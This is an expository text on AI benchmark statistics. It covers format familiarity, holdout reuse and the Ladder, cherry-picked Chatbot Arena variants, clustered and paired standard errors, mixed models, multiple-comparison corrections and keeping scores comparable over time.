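On MMLU, the fine-tuning probably just familiarized the older models with the format, rather than teaching them something the newer ones already knew. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the lettered options and scored each model by which answer it assigned the highest probability. The newer models' lead fell from 7 points to 1 without any fine-tuning. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use that kind of scoring, and the newer models had almost no lead on them until the researchers added lettered options. They then led by 11 to 12 points. Memorized questions would not explain why the lead depended on the format.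 The evidence for GSM8K is weaker, because fine-tuning on 600,000 problems could teach a model a good deal of mathematics.

The finding also affects how to interpret GSM1k, because a twin can reveal memorized problems but not practice on grade-school word problems, which helps with the old and new sets alike. The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8%, much smaller than the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K. Practice may therefore have distorted comparisons between models more than memorization did.

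Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think banning such practice is futile and propose giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

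The correction depends on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative needs only one example with an answer. The model then practices on the test questions, without the official answers, and is rewarded for giving the answer it gives most often.

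Before this treatment, models fine-tuned for mathematics scored an average of 27 points higher than the model they started from. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning actually come from familiarity. But their experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the treatment taught the original model some of the same skills.

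Both corrections require permission to train the model, which many commercial providers don't give. The corrected scores compare models after equal practice, which is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own bugs, but a company that will use a model without further training should compare the uncorrected scores.

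## Reusing a test and reporting the best of many results

A test can lose its independence from a model even if none of its tasks enter the training data. Suppose the developer of model A writes ten versions of the model's instructions, runs each on the 400 bugs and releases the version with the highest score. The test has then helped choose the model. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine-learning contests. A holdout is data kept out of training and used only for testing. Its scores are accurate as long as the model is independent of it, but changing the model in response to a score ends that independence. Repeated testing in which earlier scores guide later choices is called adaptive reuse.

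### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose the ten versions are equally good, and each would fix 62% of all bugs like these. Their scores on the 400 bugs will still differ by luck, and the highest will probably be above 62%. If the errors in the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten exceeds the true rate by 1.54 standard errors on average. Model A's standard error is 2.4 points, so the winning score will be about 3.7 points too high on average, nearly as much as the gap between models A and B.

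Versions of one model mostly fail on the same tasks, which makes the inflation smaller. If r is the correlation between the errors in two versions' scores, the expected gain is

gain = c × SE × √(1 − r)

where c is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Variants tested | c | Gain if r = 0 | Gain if r = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
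| 10 | 1.54 | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.1 points | 3.0 points |

If some versions really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. Testing the versions on tasks that weren't used to pick the winner will separate that part from the part due to chance.

### Why adaptive choices can do more damage

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the easier case, in which someone fixes a list of k models before seeing any scores. For one model, the chance that its score on n independent tasks is wrong by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k scores is that wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 2k exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

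ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n))

On 400 tasks, the limit is 6.8 points for one model, 10.2 for 100 models and 12.7 for 10,000. When the number of models k is large, the limit grows in proportion to √(log k / n), where n is the number of tasks, so a test can rank a very long list of models without much loss of accuracy.

The argument fails when each model depends on the scores of earlier ones. The sum then has to include every model that the developer might have built after any series of scores. Even if each test result were only "better" or "worse", there would be about 2ᵏ possible models after k tests. Replacing k with 2ᵏ makes the logarithm proportional to k, so the limit grows in proportion to √(k/n).

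Blum and Hardt show that errors of that size can happen. On a test of 400 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, a competitor could submit 100 answer sheets filled in at random, keep those that score at least half, and take a majority vote among them on each question. The kept sheets agree with the official answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final sheet would score about 61%, compared with about 56% for the best of the 100 random sheets. Starting from 400 random sheets, it would score about 71%. It would still get only half of any new questions right.

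A developer could accidentally do something similar on a bug-fixing test, even though random answers can't fix bugs. If they try 100 useless changes to a harness, keep each one that seemed to raise the score and then combine them, any gain in the combined score would be due to chance.

### Two ways to limit what a score reveals

One remedy is to tell developers less after each test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for developers who also have training data of the same kind as the holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a program called Thresholdout that stands between the developer and the holdout:

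1. The developer submits a model, and the program measures its accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, for example one point plus some random noise, the program returns the training accuracy. The developer learns only that the two agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
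4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Adding noise to the answers keeps any single holdout task from influencing them much, an idea from research on protecting people's privacy in databases. The number of models developers can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit (do much better on the training data than on new data) grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size.

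The guarantee is of little use for a benchmark with 400 tasks. To keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.4 million holdout tasks, even with a budget of one. The theorem covers the worst case, so a smaller holdout may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. It keeps only the best score accurate and doesn't report a score for every submission:

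1. The organizer scores a new model on the holdout.
2. If the model beats the team's best announced score by more than a set margin, the organizer announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise the organizer repeats the old best score.

With a margin of two points, a team's announced score can rise only about 50 times, however many models it submits. The worst-case error grows roughly with the cube root of (log k / n), where k is now the number of submissions, so it rises very slowly with k. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved this error bound by adding randomness.

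A second version of the Ladder calculates the margin from the results, as one standard error of the difference between the new model's score and the previous best. Suppose the best version of model A has solved 248 of the 400 bugs, or 62%. A new version solves 24 that the old one missed and misses 16 that the old one solved. The two versions differ on 40 bugs, so the standard error of the difference is about √40/400, or 1.6 points, and the organizer would announce the two-point rise to 64%. If the new version gained 23 bugs and lost 17, the rise would be only 1.5 points and the organizer would repeat 62%.

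Blum and Hardt tried this version of the Ladder on 1,785 submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The contest had little overfitting, so the result suggests only that the Ladder does little harm.

Both remedies require an organizer who keeps the answers secret. They can't protect a benchmark like SWE-bench, whose tests are public, because developers can score their own models as often as they like.

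### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about choosing the best of many results concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. To rank the models, the site assumes that each model i has a strength πᵢ and beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). It estimates the strengths from the votes and reports them on a logarithmic scale, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

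In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models. They found that some developers tested many unnamed variants and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 variants on the main site shortly before it launched Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's ranking for image tasks. Google had ten, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

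Two identical copies of a Cohere model, entered to measure the effect of luck, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but it supports the criticism, because a developer with several entries can publish the one that scored highest by luck. The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation. A summary in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50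 variants and 3,000 votes, and said that new votes would gradually remove it.

Arena's figure is plausible for variants of equal quality. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 equal variants would be about 14 points too high. When variants differ in quality, a developer with many entries also finds a better model, at least by the standards of Arena's voters. Arena considers this good because a benchmark should help people find the best model. Once enough people have voted on the released model, its score supports a claim about that model. It gives less support to a claim that one company's models are generally better, because a company with 27 entries can beat a company that makes better models on average but enters only one.

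Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that publishing the hidden scores would also help people judge how well companies build models. He was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address the cherry-picking of variants. Meta's Llama 4 entry had already caused confusion, and Arena said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customized for human preference.

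Arena has since changed how it labels scores, but it still lets developers test variants privately. In May 2025, the site, then called LMArena, began marking a released model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any score that includes votes from before the release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena gives the results for unreleased variants only to their developers, so readers can't tell how many attempts produced a score.

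### Unequal access to Arena's data

Developers whose models take part in Arena also receive prompts from its visitors, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Fully open-source models, counted separately, had received 8.9%. Arena objected that the true share for open models was 40.9%. The paper's two categories add up to 38.6%, so the difference comes mostly from which models are counted as open.

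The prompts are useful for training because many recur. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word. To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data and compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
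| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on general academic knowledge fell slightly. Arena pointed out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't show that human votes would have changed as much. The experiment is still good evidence that Arena data can improve a model on prompts like Arena's without improving it elsewhere.

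### Where reuse did less harm than expected

In the repeated ImageNet test, newer models, which had benefited from the most tuning on the old images, lost slightly less accuracy on the new ones than older models did. This was reassuring, because researchers had reused some older benchmarks for a decade and had good reason to expect serious overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images, and found that accuracy fell by 3% to 15%.

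With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for only about a point of the drop either way. The scores closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old test would get 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would get 68.6%, so a ten-point lead would grow to about 11 points. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so later models extended their lead over earlier ones even more, and the order of the models again hardly changed.

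In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained most of the drop on ImageNet. Recht's team had tried to make the new images as easy to recognize as the old ones by matching the share of people who agreed that an image fitted its label. But only about ten people judged each image, so some unclear images got high ratings by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 people judge each image, average agreement was lower for the new images (80.7%) than for the old ones (85.2%).

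Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. Adaptive reuse might account for some of the remainder, but so might other differences between the images.

Kaggle contests offer a more direct test. Competitors see their scores on one holdout throughout the contest, and a second holdout, used only once, determines the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Liao and colleagues list similar findings for several other benchmarks, but caution that most of the evidence comes from classification, where a model chooses among fixed categories.

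Blum and Hardt suggest one reason for these results. A researcher who uses the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. The models also tend to fail on the same examples, so the best score depends less on luck.

The large size of the tests probably helped too. ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images, so a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, and picking the best of ten equal models would add less than 0.3 points to the reported score. On a test of 400 bug-fixing tasks, the same choice could add 3.7 points. The good record of large image benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that developers can safely reuse a small agent benchmark.

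### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, who helped to devise both remedies, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, not their scores. Accuracy changes even between similar datasets, but the order of models often stays the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

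One likely reason is that a harder test lowers every model's score by a similar amount, so their order stays the same. This pattern holds best when the models have had the same training data and are tested on a single task. Hardt gives three reasons why it may not hold for language models.

The first is unequal practice on the test's format, for which his remedy is the equal training used in the Train-before-Test experiments.

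Another problem arises when testers combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task is a voter, and no voting system is perfect. More varied tasks make the overall ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes, such as the addition of weak models. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average rank on three benchmarks:

| Model | Ranks with two models | Average | Ranks with four models | Average |
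| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | 1, 1, 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 |
| C | – | – | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 |
| D | – | – | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |

Adding C and D moves B ahead of A, although A and B have not changed and both beat C and D overall. Averaging the scores themselves would avoid this, but benchmarks with widely spread scores would then count for more.

Hardt's last concern is that people are running out of ways to judge models more capable than themselves. Models can judge each other, but they tend to favor themselves. Statistical methods can correct this bias using a few human judgments. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would.

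### Choosing which benchmarks to report

A developer can also gain from luck by testing one model on many benchmarks and publishing only the flattering results. Suppose models A and B are equally good, with scores around 60%, and A's developer compares them on 20 benchmarks with 400 separate tasks each. There is a 99% chance that A will lead on at least five. If the developer reports the five largest leads, they will average about 4.2 points. If the developer had named five benchmarks in advance, A would have had only a 3% chance of leading on all five.

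Statistical tests on the published results would not reveal the problem, because they don't account for how the five benchmarks were selected. Readers would need to know how many benchmarks the developer ran. They can get some idea by comparing a launch announcement with the developer's previous one and with those of its competitors, and asking why any familiar benchmark is missing. There may be a good reason. OpenAI, for example, stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after finding broken tasks, and published its audit. If a benchmark disappears without explanation, the new model may have done badly on it.

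## Calculating uncertainty when tasks are related

Even when a developer reports every result, readers need to know how much chance could have affected each one. Model A's standard error of 2.4 points is probably too small, because the usual formula treats all 400 bugs as unrelated. If model A makes an error about how a repository's code is organized, it may fail to fix several bugs there for the same reason, so ten bugs from one repository provide less information than ten from different ones.

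### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure this overlap with the within-group correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results from the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if a model always solves either all of a group's tasks or none. With groups of m tasks, the usual formula understates the variance of the score by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula comes from counting pairs. The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Ten tasks have ten variances and 90 such pairs. If every task has the same variance, each covariance is ρ times that variance, so the total is 10 + 90ρ times the variance of one task, instead of 10 times. Dividing by 10 gives 1 + 9ρ.

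If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. Model A's standard error rises by a factor of √2.8, from 2.4 to 4.1 points, and the 400 tasks count as about 143 unrelated ones. The 95% interval widens from 57%–67% to 54%–70%.

Much current practice follows Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who recommends a clustered standard error that doesn't require estimating ρ first. It can be written as

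SE = (1/n) × √(Σ d²)

where d is the number of tasks a model solved in a repository minus the number expected at its average rate. Model A averages 6.2 out of 10, so a repository where it solved nine adds 2.8² = 7.84 to the sum, and one where it solved three adds 10.24. If the 40 squares add up to 264, the standard error is √264/400, or 4.1 points.

Miller compared the two methods on real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.1. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88. The MGSM ratio implies a within-group correlation of about 0.28, so 0.2 is not an extreme assumption for groups of ten.

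Bugs from the same repository seem to be less alike than that. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) analyzed 129 sets of results on SWE-bench Verified and found a median correlation of 0.034 within repositories. With that correlation, model A's standard error would be 2.8 points. But even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. SWE-bench Verified averages 42 tasks per repository, so its design effect would be about 2.4 even if every repository had the same number of tasks.

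The correlation is much higher when tasks are variants of one another. In GSM-Symbolic, which uses templates to generate many versions of each grade-school mathematics problem, Qiu estimated it at 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Going from five to ten versions per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%, so greater precision requires more templates.

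### Comparing two models task by task

Models A and B attempted the same 400 bugs, with these results:

| | B solved | B failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A solved | 202 | 46 |
| A failed | 30 | 122 |

Someone who had only the two scores would combine their standard errors and get √(2.4² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points, for the four-point gap. That overstates the uncertainty. If the benchmark happens to contain easy bugs, both scores rise and the gap hardly changes. A paired comparison therefore uses the difference between the models on each task. The 202 bugs that both solved and the 122 that both failed contribute differences of zero. If b is the number solved only by A and c the number solved only by B, then

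SE = (1/n) × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) = (1/400) × √(76 − 0.64) = 2.2 points

The 95% interval for the gap is −0.3 to 8.3 points. If the 76 disagreements were tosses of a fair coin, they would split at least as unevenly as 46 to 30 about one time in twelve.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) made such comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models of similar accuracy was about the same as that of one model's score. When a developer publishes only totals, readers can therefore use one model's standard error as a rough estimate of the standard error of the gap between two such models. Two models can also differ significantly even when their error bars overlap.

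Grouping also affects the uncertainty of the gap, but usually less than it affects that of each score. The effect of a repository that is hard for both models mostly cancels out, so grouping matters mainly when one model's advantage is larger in some repositories than in others. If the within-group correlation of the differences is 0.03, the design effect is 1.27, the standard error is 2.4 points and the interval is −0.8 to 8.8. A solved more of these bugs on this occasion, and the data favor the claim that it is better at similar bugs, but they don't rule out that B is equally good or slightly better.

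A builder can work out in advance how large a benchmark has to be. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the differences)/δ²

unrelated tasks. The variance here is 0.188, so detecting a four-point gap takes about 920 unrelated tasks, or about 1,170 in groups of ten with a design effect of 1.27.

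### What more runs can reduce

Scores also vary from run to run. If every task gets K runs, then

SE² = (task variance + run variance/K)/n

Task variance measures how much a model's chance of success differs between tasks. Extra runs don't affect it, because they repeat the same tasks. If model A's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, its standard errors would be as follows.

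| Runs per task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy, unrelated tasks | Generalized accuracy, ρ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

More runs would make the estimate of model A's generalized accuracy only slightly more precise, but they would make the comparison with model B much more precise. If B varies as much between runs as A does, run variation alone gives the gap a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points, which is nearly all of the 2.2-point standard error before grouping is included. Two runs of A would differ on about 72 bugs, almost as many as the 76 on which A and B differ. Five runs of each model would reduce the standard error of the gap, including the effect of grouping, from 2.4 to 1.5 points. If the average gap were still four points, the interval would be 1 to 7 points, and the claim that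 A is better at similar bugs would have good support.

Wang found that variation between runs usually exceeds variation between tasks in paired comparisons. In one SWE-bench Verified comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, the task component of the standard error was about a sixth of the run component. Comparisons of models whose strengths differ more would have a larger task component, which more runs can't reduce.

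Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove run variation, even though it uses less computation, because it can increase the variance between tasks. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature zero, every chance above 50% becomes a certain success and every other chance a certain failure. This eliminates the run variance but triples the task variance from 1/12 to 1/4.

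The formula also assumes that luck affects each task separately. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that scores on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a test of agents, varied more between runs than they would if this were true. Testers should therefore compare the overall scores of several runs, in addition to calculating run variance from individual tasks.

### Clark's criticism of psycholinguistics

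Psychologists had the same problem with words. To find out whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs, an experimenter might time 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The usual analysis in the early 1970s treated the people as a sample from a population but the words as fixed, as if those 40 were the whole language. A significant result showed that other people would probably respond in the same way to the same words, but not that the result would hold for other nouns and verbs, and often it didn't. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

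Clark's remedy was to analyze the data twice. The statistic F₁ compares the effect with the variation between people, and F₂ compares it with the variation between words. A combined statistic then accounts for both:

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

In an experiment of this size, a value above about 4 is significant. If F₁ is 12 and F₂ is 5, each is significant on its own, but min F′ is 60/17, or about 3.5, which is not.

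Forster and Dickinson tested these statistics by simulation in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. When words differed little, the combined test was too conservative and missed real effects. Raaijmakers and colleagues wrote in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (1999) that Clark's criticism changed how psychologists analyzed such experiments over the next 20 years, but that many had misunderstood it.

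In a benchmark, the tasks correspond to the words and the runs to the people. A tester makes the mistake Clark described by running two models a thousand times on the same 400 bugs, calculating the margin of error from the runs alone, and then making a claim about bugs in general. In the experiment with nouns and verbs, a few hard verbs could create a difference by themselves. The mistake is less serious here because both models attempt the same bugs.

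### Mixed models

Many psychologists and linguists now use mixed models, which handle several sources of variation in one analysis. Keller and colleagues recommend a version for right-or-wrong answers, the generalized linear mixed model, to AI evaluators. In a simple model of this type, the chance p that model k solves task i follows

ln(p/(1 − p)) = aₖ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here aₖ is the model's ability, and uᵢ is how much easier or harder than average the task is. The left-hand side converts a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. The analysis estimates each model's ability separately but treats the tasks as a sample from a population whose spread is σ.

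Suppose model A's ability is 0.66 and σ is 1.5. Its chance of solving a bug of average difficulty is 66%. The chance falls to 30% for a bug one standard deviation harder and rises to 90% for one that is one standard deviation easier. Averaged over bugs of all difficulties, its chance is about 62%. To account for repositories, the analyst adds a second random term that is the same for every bug in a repository.

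This simple model assumes that task difficulties follow a bell curve and that results are independent once ability and difficulty are known. It also assumes that each task is equally difficult for every model, which is doubtful when one model is better at fixing web bugs and another at numerical software. *TRIAGE* (2024), a benchmark of medical decisions in mass-casualty emergencies, relaxes this assumption by letting the differences between models vary from question to question.

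The choice of method can affect the conclusion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. When the researchers averaged the results for each paper, the gap in correctness between the best human reviewer and GPT-5.2 was barely significant (p = 0.046). A mixed model gave p < 0.001. The researchers attribute this difference to the mixed model's greater statistical power. But the model allowed only the overall level of correctness to vary between papers and assumed that the gap between reviewers was constant, which may account for some of the apparent precision.

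Keller and colleagues tested their approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge. NIST illustrates the results with GPQA Diamond, where the methods gave similar scores but different margins of error:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
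| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual formula | Too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Averages that use the repeated runs | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

The usual formula gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from the choice of test questions. This variation is also why two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, if models A and B had an average gap of 2.5 points over five runs, the interval for the gap would be 0.6 to 4.4 points for these 400 bugs, but −0.5 to 5.5 points, which includes zero, for similar bugs.

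A mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. The tested models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical arguments to check. On the table problems, their results were more consistent between runs but varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more for the table score, and adding runs would improve it more for the logic score. On GPQA Diamond, the models found chemistry questions hardest, and the question writers' difficulty labels predicted little about which questions the models would fail. Evaluators can use such estimates to choose which questions to check.

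### Intervals for small tests

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialized benchmarks have too few tasks to rely on this theorem. They simulated tests in which they knew the true success rate. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it even less often.

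The failure is most obvious when a model solves all or none of the tasks. If it solves 20 out of 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a 1927 formula included in many statistics programs, gives 84% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives almost the same answer. For model A's 248 out of 400, the Wilson interval and the usual one differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point at either end, so the objection matters little for 400 unrelated tasks.

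Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures in small tests with grouped tasks and in paired comparisons, and prefer Bayesian methods for both. Their main simulations somewhat favored those methods, because the success rates came from the same distribution that the Bayesian calculation assumed. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were still generally at least as reliable as the usual ones.

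When tasks are related, the number of groups matters more than the number of tasks. Qiu tested a common method of estimating the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 GSM-Symbolic templates and 85% of the time with ten. On samples of 40 SWE-bench tasks, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories and never when they came from one, since a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ.

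The remedy is to estimate the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiply the usual standard error by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for grouped tasks back to between 93% and 98%. It worked less well when each task counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, where coverage with ten templates was only 76%.

The talk *Measuring LLM Effectiveness* also criticizes Miller's paper, calling it "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" because generalized linear models already solve nearly all variants of the problem. Anyone with a table of results can calculate a clustered or paired standard error in a few lines of code, whereas a mixed model takes more skill but can handle many models, prompts and groups together.

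### Comparing many models

The 22 models in the NIST study form 231 pairs. If all 22 were equally good and a tester compared every pair at the 5% significance level, about 12 pairs would appear to differ by chance. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It makes even one false finding unlikely, but it hides many real differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among the differences a tester reports. The tester ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × (its rank)/m. That p-value and all those ranked before it count as significant. With five p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.024, 0.2 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. Under Bonferroni's method, only the first would be.

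Either correction works only if the tester includes every comparison that could have led to a reported finding. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared models' answers under several conditions, including with and without search. It applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to its main tests, labelled the rest exploratory and reported their p-values uncorrected. This is reasonable as long as the researchers choose the main tests before they see the results.

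### Publishing the result of every task

Readers can't make most of these calculations from total scores alone. For example, if models A and B scored 62% and 58% on the same 400 bugs, their results could differ on as few as 16 bugs or as many as 320. The standard error of the gap could then be anywhere from 1.0 to 4.5 points, so the same two scores could be strong evidence that A is better or almost none. Readers could calculate the standard error if they had a file with one row per task, giving its repository and each model's result on each run.

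*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such files should be the norm and should also include the questions, the models' responses and the test conditions. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive that uses a common format for more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 benchmark questions.

Task-level results also help builders plan new tests and find faulty tasks. Qiu could predict the precision of a typical new SWE-bench evaluation from the public results of as few as three earlier submissions. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes a method that flags questions on which generally stronger models do worse than weaker ones, which often happens because the answer key is wrong. On nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty. The method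 needs results from about 60 to 80 models, far more than most builders can afford to test themselves.

The main objections to publishing each task's result and group are the extra work and the risk that published questions and answers will end up in training data. A benchmark's builder can avoid most of the second problem by replacing each task's text with a random number, because calculating a standard error requires only the results and the groups. But developers who know which secret tasks a model started passing or failing after their latest change can tune it to the test much faster than they could from a total score. Only auditors should therefore see a secret benchmark's results for each task until the builder retires the tasks.

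## Keeping scores comparable over time

Suppose the best score on the bug-fixing benchmark rose from 58% in 2025 to 70% in 2026. Better models are the obvious explanation, but a trend line also reflects four other changes:

- A company may change a model, or the product around it, without changing the name.
- The tasks may change, because answers go out of date and other people update the websites and software that the tasks use.
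- More of the test may reach the models' training data, which the detection methods described earlier only partly reveal.
- The best models may come so close to the maximum score that the test no longer separates them, so progress seems to stop.

### Changes behind a model's name

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, to limit final answers to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating user complaints, the company ran broader tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

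Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two other changes that spring, including a lower default level of reasoning effort from March 4 to April 7. None of the changes affected programmers who used the models directly. But someone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings in February and again in mid-March would have compared two different levels of reasoning effort under the same product name.

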